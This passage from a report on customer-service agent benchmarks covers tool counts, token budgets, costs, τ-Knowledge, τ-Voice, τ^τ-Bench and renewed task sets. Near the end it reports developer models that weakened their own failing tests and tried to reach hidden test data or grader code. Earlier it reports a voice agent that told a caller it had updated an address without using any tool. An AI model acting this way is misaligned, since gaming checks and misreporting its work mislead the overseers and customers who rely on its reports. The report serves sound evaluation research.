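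More tools also raised average success, probably because agents found useful tools that the benchmark doesn't list as necessary. But token use on the enterprise tasks rose from 27 million to 76 million. A company that adds tools to a working agent may therefore see its average success improve while the agent fails some tasks it used to complete and each conversation costs more. Rerunning the old tasks after every change would reveal those failures.

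An agent sometimes fails a task after it gets more specialists, even though it solved the task with fewer. Judging from the logs, it tends to stop calling a specialist it had used when it succeeded, and it rarely wastes time on irrelevant new ones. The set of specialists it called changed by 25% on the tasks it newly failed, compared with 13% on those it still solved.

Letting agents learn from experience helped in some cases. The best memory system raised success on the enterprise tasks from 30.2% to 38.6% with the full set of tools, but on the other collection it did slightly worse than no memory. On that collection, two other methods preserved performance on old tasks better but did worse on newly introduced ones.

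EvoHarnessBench changes only what an agent has to work with. Nobody seems to have tested rules the same way, by rewriting a shop's policy while keeping its tools and customers fixed. Such a test would show whether an agent reads the policy or relies on what it has learned shops usually allow.

### Token budgets and the cost of a score

A score also depends on how much text, measured in tokens, the agent may process before it has to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that tests with a fixed token budget can miss much of what an agent can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of success against tokens instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

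Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress appear faster, as the upward trend in task length among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

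A tight token budget can make a benchmark look saturated. Longer tasks need more tokens, so if every strong agent runs out on the same long tasks, their scores will be close even if their abilities differ. Rerunning the failed tasks with a larger budget would show whether this has happened.

These results may not apply fully to customer service, which AISI didn't test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues report the underlying experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. A customer-service agent can't retry after sending a refund to the wrong card. AISI found that more compute helps most when agents can check their own work, as with code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

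There is some evidence that thinking longer helps in τ-bench. *TAU-bench Airline* lists o4-mini at 36% with low reasoning effort and 56% with high effort (the better of two entries for each). The cost of the whole run rose from $7.14 to $11.36. These are single runs of 50 tasks, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

More spending doesn't reliably buy a better score, however. On the same leaderboard, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 both reached 54%, but the run cost $14.56 with o3 and $180.49 with Opus. That is $0.54 per solved task compared with $6.68. Another o4-mini entry with high effort cost $20.57 and scored only 18%, presumably because a different program ran the model. (The costs ignore discounts for repeated input, which can be large when every request includes the same long policy.)

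When success rates are tied, cost may be the main remaining difference. Dong and colleagues found a 7.3-fold difference in the number of tokens that six tied agents used in a typical Terminal-Bench run.

The right way to combine success and cost into one number depends on the business. If staff take over every failed conversation at a cost of $10, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and costs $0.10 per conversation to run has an average total cost of $1.10 per conversation. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and costs $0.60 to run has the same average total. The second agent is the better choice if staff time is more expensive, and the first is better if it is cheaper. Failures that nobody notices, such as a refund to the wrong card, can cost far more than $10, which favours the more accurate agent.

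## Tests with company documents, speech and agent-building

When the strongest agents all pass a test, its developers can write harder tasks of the same kind or, as Sierra has mostly done, change what the agent has to do. Sierra's τ³-bench, released in March 2026, corrected the old tasks and added two new tests, one in which the agent has to find a bank's rules in a large collection of documents and another in which it serves customers by phone. In a third test, released in September, a model has to build a customer-service agent. Sierra sells such agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that this work is hard. Independent testers have run the first two of these tests, which reduces this concern.

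### A bank's 698 documents

In τ-bench's shop, the agent's instructions contain the whole policy and describe every tool. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only some general rules and puts everything else in 698 documents from a fictional bank. The documents total about 195,000 tokens and cover accounts, fees, promotions and internal procedures. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The longest takes 33 calls.

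Most of the tools are hidden as well. The agent starts with 14, and the other 51 appear only in the documents. One document explains what to do after the bank approves a complaint about missing cash-back points. The agent has to unlock a tool called `update_transaction_rewards_3847`, work out the correct number of points and enter it. The digits make the name practically impossible to guess, so an agent that never finds the document can't correct the points.

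Shi and colleagues tested three means of search:

- Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the agent's query.
- Embedding search compares the query and the documents by meaning and returns the closest matches.
- With a command line, the agent treats the documents as files and can list, search and read them however it likes.

The grader compares the final database with the expected one, as in τ-bench. The instructions warn that unlocking a tool without using it "causes issues in database logging", so the database also seems to record which tools the agent unlocked. An agent could therefore fail a task for unlocking a tool it never used, which no customer would notice.

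### A disputed transaction and a credit limit

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a card transaction and also get a higher credit limit. Based on the paper and the outline in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a successful episode goes roughly like this:

1. The customer makes both requests. The agent checks two personal details, such as a date of birth and a phone number, and logs that it has verified the customer.
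2. It searches the documents and finds the policies on disputes and credit limits.
3. It notices that the policies interact. The bank automatically rejects a credit limit increase while a dispute is pending.
4. It unlocks the tools named in the procedures and uses them in the right order, which Shi and colleagues describe as resolving the dispute before requesting the increase.
5. The customer later makes a claim that contradicts the policy, and the agent doesn't act on it.

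Many agents simply handled the two requests in the order the customer made them, so they failed.

Another task tests whether the agent believes the customer too readily. The agent files a dispute, and the system replies that it is under review. The customer then says the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking the dispute's status.

### What the agents do with the right documents

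When agents had to search for documents, GPT-5.2 did best, solving 25.5% of tasks with the command line. No combination of model and search method solved more than 13.4% of tasks in all four trials. Shi and colleagues then gave each agent exactly the documents that the task required. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in this test, solving 39.7% of tasks.

In the dispute task, this removes the second step and the search for tools in the fourth. The agent still has to notice the conflict between the policies, act in the right order and doubt the customer's claim. The 39.7% therefore measures only how well an agent applies the bank's rules once it has them. Errors by the simulated customer explain few of the remaining failures, since reviewers found critical ones in only 4 of 194 conversations.

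The two headline scores come from different models, so the difference between them isn't the cost of searching. Comparing each model with itself gives a better estimate:

| Model | Best result with search | With the right documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 15 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 16 points |

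For all three models, most of the failures remain when the agent is given the right documents and doesn't have to search. But the agent then also learns which rules matter and doesn't see hundreds of documents that could distract it. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents in the instructions, which also removed the need to search, the best score was only about 12%. GPT-5.2 was one of the models with that score, so the irrelevant documents lowered its score by about 20 points.

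Task length alone could explain much of the remaining difficulty. An agent with an independent 90% chance of getting each call right would complete about 37% of tasks that take 9.5 calls ($0.9^{9.5} \approx 0.37$), so a score near 40% is possible even if no single step is very hard. Comparing success on short and long tasks would show how much of the difficulty comes from the interacting rules.

The dispute task is also atypical. A language model sorted the failures by cause and attributed only about 5% to actions in the wrong order and 4% to trusting the customer too much. The largest of the paper's four groups, at about 23%, was inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards.

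Unlike the older tasks, the test measures whether an agent can find out during a conversation what it is able to do. Later models have become better at this. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 solved 37.4% of tasks with an average of 9.1 searches per task, whereas GPT-5.2 made 19.4 searches. GPT-5.5 also searched again when the conversation changed, for instance when a customer became frustrated. Sierra says that the share of tasks solved in all four trials more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. However, the 9.3% comes from the setup with the best average, and another GPT-5.2 setup had reached 13.4%.

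At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has doubled in nine months, but some of the gain may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to new versions of the tasks and a corrected grader. It reported that most models' overall index moved by less than a point, but their banking scores could have changed much more. Banking made up 5% of the index by September, so a 20-point change in banking would move the index by one point.

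The top three are also less than one task apart, although each still fails about half of the tasks.

### The same tasks by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from the text benchmark, with the same tools and policies, but the agent and customer communicate by speech. The grader still checks the final state. A language model checks whether the agent said the required facts, because an exact text match would fail too many correct spoken answers.

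GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, including the occasional "um", and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Other software adds traffic noise or a barking dog, compresses the sound like a phone line and drops small pieces of it. The agent and the caller exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds and can talk at the same time. Every two seconds of the call, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt. The simulation can pause while that model runs, and the agent doesn't detect the pause.

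Ray and colleagues tested one voice system from each of three companies. In the clean condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt, and there is no background noise. The realistic condition adds other accents, noise, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room. These are the average success rates:

| Agent | Text | Clean call | Realistic call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
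| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google | – | 31% | 26% |

The table suggests that speech itself does not explain most of the gap between text and voice. Of the 47 points between GPT-5 and the best voice agent on realistic calls, 31 are the difference between the two text models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. Only 3 separate GPT-4.1 from the best voice agent on clean calls, and the other 13 come from realistic conditions. The plain-language summary of *τ-Voice* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, instead attributes the gap largely to speech itself.

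This breakdown is rough because every row is a different model. Results also vary widely between domains, which the averages don't show. xAI's voice agent was far behind GPT-4.1 on retail (48% on clean calls compared with 76%) but far ahead on telecom (58% compared with 34%). The lack of reasoning is partly due to speech itself, since a text agent can think for a minute before replying, but a caller would have to wait in silence.

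#### How one misheard letter ends a task

Suppose Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, phones the shop and spells her first name. The agent hears N-E-I instead of M-E-I, looks up "Nei Davis" with her postcode, and finds no such customer. It can't process the return until it has identified her. If it never corrects the letter, the database stays unchanged and the episode fails, however well the agent would have handled the rest. In the text version, the agent receives the name exactly as Mei typed it.

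Agents are more likely to make mistakes in longer strings. An agent that hears each character correctly 99% of the time gets a 20-character email address right about 82% of the time. At 97% per character, this falls to 54%. The agent can ask the caller to repeat the address and is instructed to ask for the spelling. But Ray and colleagues found that agents often got names and addresses wrong even after callers spelled them letter by letter, and some stopped responding after several failed attempts.

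Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that agents had mostly passed under easier conditions. The agent's first critical mistake was mishearing in 26 calls, faulty reasoning in 29 and making something up in 12. One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool.

On retail tasks, accents lowered the average success rate by 10 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the rate by 18 points for xAI's agent but only 1 for Google's, so one company's customers could get much worse service than the average suggests. Ray and colleagues advise caution about the sizes of these effects because the accents came from a speech program.

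τ-Voice clearly tests something new, since an agent that handles the shop's rules perfectly can still fail to hear a name. But part of the difficulty comes from the way the shop identifies customers. A company could recognise callers by their phone number or let them type a customer number on the keypad, and many of these failures would disappear without a better model. The simulated caller also makes some things easier. It has perfect memory and more patience than real people, and the success rate doesn't fall if the agent keeps interrupting. xAI's agent did so in 84% of turns.

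#### Two sets of later scores

Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30% for a model released in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The largest jump came when xAI added reasoning to its voice model, which is consistent with the large gap between the two text models. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis tested the same xAI model, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, and got only 52.1%. A 15-point difference on 278 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, so the two test setups probably differ.

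The latest score comes from a weaker source, a retailer's blog. Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1* gives the next version 56.5% in August 2026. The post's figure for Google's model matches Artificial Analysis's, so the 56.5% probably belongs to the same series. Comparing it with Sierra's 67% would wrongly suggest that the new version was worse.

### Building an agent from a company's records

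For all the tests so far, people had prepared the policy and the tools. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), give this work to a model, which they call the developer. It has eight hours and no internet access, and it receives some or all of the following:

- The company's records, such as handbooks, chat logs, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls. The benchmark has 2,868 of these for four businesses.
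- A simulated client, who knows requirements that aren't in the records and reveals them only if the developer asks.
- Access to the company's live data through its own software, which sometimes has deliberate faults.
- An earlier, flawed version of the agent.
- A list of about 20 models that the finished agent can use, and a budget per conversation.

The developer can write its own practice conversations but never sees the real test. After it submits the agent, simulated customers talk to that agent, and a grader checks the final database and what the agent told them. The developer's score is

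$$S = \max\left(0,\ \bar{r} - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar{c}}{b} - 1\right)\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the share of conversations that pass, $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of a conversation and $b$ is the budget. An agent that passes 49% of conversations but costs 10% more than the budget scores 39%. One developer's agent passed 49% in practice at three times the budget. The developer saw both figures, submitted it anyway and scored 0.

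The researchers changed the names and rules of the public airline and shop, so a developer couldn't rely on remembering them from its training data.

#### Why the best developer passed under a quarter

Claude Opus 5 came first of six configurations. Its agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol's with 22.0%. Agents built by an expert with a model's help passed 82.2%. Opus 5's results vary enormously by business:

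| Business | Building tasks | Facts in the policy | Result with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | 85 | 55.9% |
| Retail | 6 | 119 | 72.8% |
| Telecom | 6 | 155 | 48.2% |
| Banking | 35 | 2,969 | 5.9% |

Banking makes up two-thirds of the tasks. If the four businesses counted equally, Opus 5 would score about 46%, so the headline figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

The developers did badly on banking mainly because they didn't read enough. On the tasks with the full set of bank records, they searched by keyword and opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. When a customer asked one of the finished agents to recommend a credit card, it replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

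The developers also rarely talked to the client. One searched three times for a memo stating a minimum deposit, then gave up and submitted the agent without asking the client, who would have told it the amount, $2,500. Developers that asked at least four questions scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.16 for those that asked none. Some of this difference may come from easier tasks or better developers, since nobody assigned the number of questions at random.

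The developers experimented little with the design. In 92% of cases, they built a single model that calls tools in a loop. In a separate telecom experiment, a one-line hint to sort requests by purpose and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%. In six runs, the developer weakened its own failing tests instead of fixing the agent. In 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the coding program, the developer tried to find the hidden test data, the grader's code or similar information. No attempt succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the developer's environment.

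The expert's 82.2% shows that a good agent can be built within the budget, but it isn't a typical human score. The expert was one of the benchmark's authors and already knew all the facts the developers had to find. The researchers also reported the strongest version they had measured for each task, which favours the reference.

The expert's banking agents had a 79.8% pass rate, while the best score on the ordinary banking test is 51%. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from how the bank stores its rules. A company might therefore gain more from reorganising its documents than from switching to a better model.

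Of Sierra's three tests, this one changes the agent's job the most, adding the work of asking a client for requirements, comparing designs and staying within a budget. The overall score hardly isolates these abilities, though, because it depends heavily on reading thousands of banking records. Each configuration built only one agent per task, at a total cost of about $3,000 for Opus 5, so the small gap between the top two may be chance. The launch results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which led Artificial Analysis's overall index that month.

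### Renewed tasks and comparable scores

A benchmark can also stay current by replacing its tasks regularly. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) does this for office workflows and the repair of digital workspaces. It collects public signals of which workflows people want automated, groups and weights them, and turns them into candidate tasks. It then selects tasks partly for how well they distinguish between current models. Each run of this process produces a dated snapshot. The first covers 105 tasks, 18 simulated services and 13 models. Its graders look for evidence of what the agent did.

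The paper argues that a fixed benchmark can remain perfectly reproducible while users move on to other kinds of work. *RealClawBench* (2026) offers a way to measure this. It compares the mix of tasks in several benchmarks with real sessions in which developers used an agent called OpenClaw. One of its measures is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of benchmark tasks of type $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of real sessions of that type. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no task types. Claw-Eval, the fixed benchmark with a safety multiplier, had a distance of 0.538 from an earlier set of sessions and 0.621 from a later one.

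The distance grew, as *Claw-Eval-Live* would predict, but most of it was there from the start, so regular updates prevent only the growth. The rest depends on whose work the benchmark was meant to represent, and Claw-Eval wasn't designed to match these developers. Public signals may not match them either, since the tasks people write about automating can differ from the ones they give an agent.

New tasks also make progress harder to measure. Suppose the best agent scores 60% on a spring snapshot and a new agent scores 60% on the autumn one. The new agent may be no better, or the autumn tasks may be harder. Harder tasks are more likely when tasks are chosen to separate current models, because this removes the ones every agent already solves. As with corrected benchmarks, the remedy is to run the old agent on the new tasks. If the spring agent scored 48% on the autumn tasks, the new agent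 would be 12 points better on them.

Keeping tasks fixed, rather than renewing them, also lets researchers compare agents on the same tasks. Ray and colleagues could compare voice agents with text agents only because both had done the same 278 tasks.

Artificial Analysis combines the two approaches. It replaced the banking tasks in its index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows, but still publishes banking scores separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on the new test with partial credit but completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full without breaking a rule. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys, as Amazon and others did for τ-bench's public tasks.
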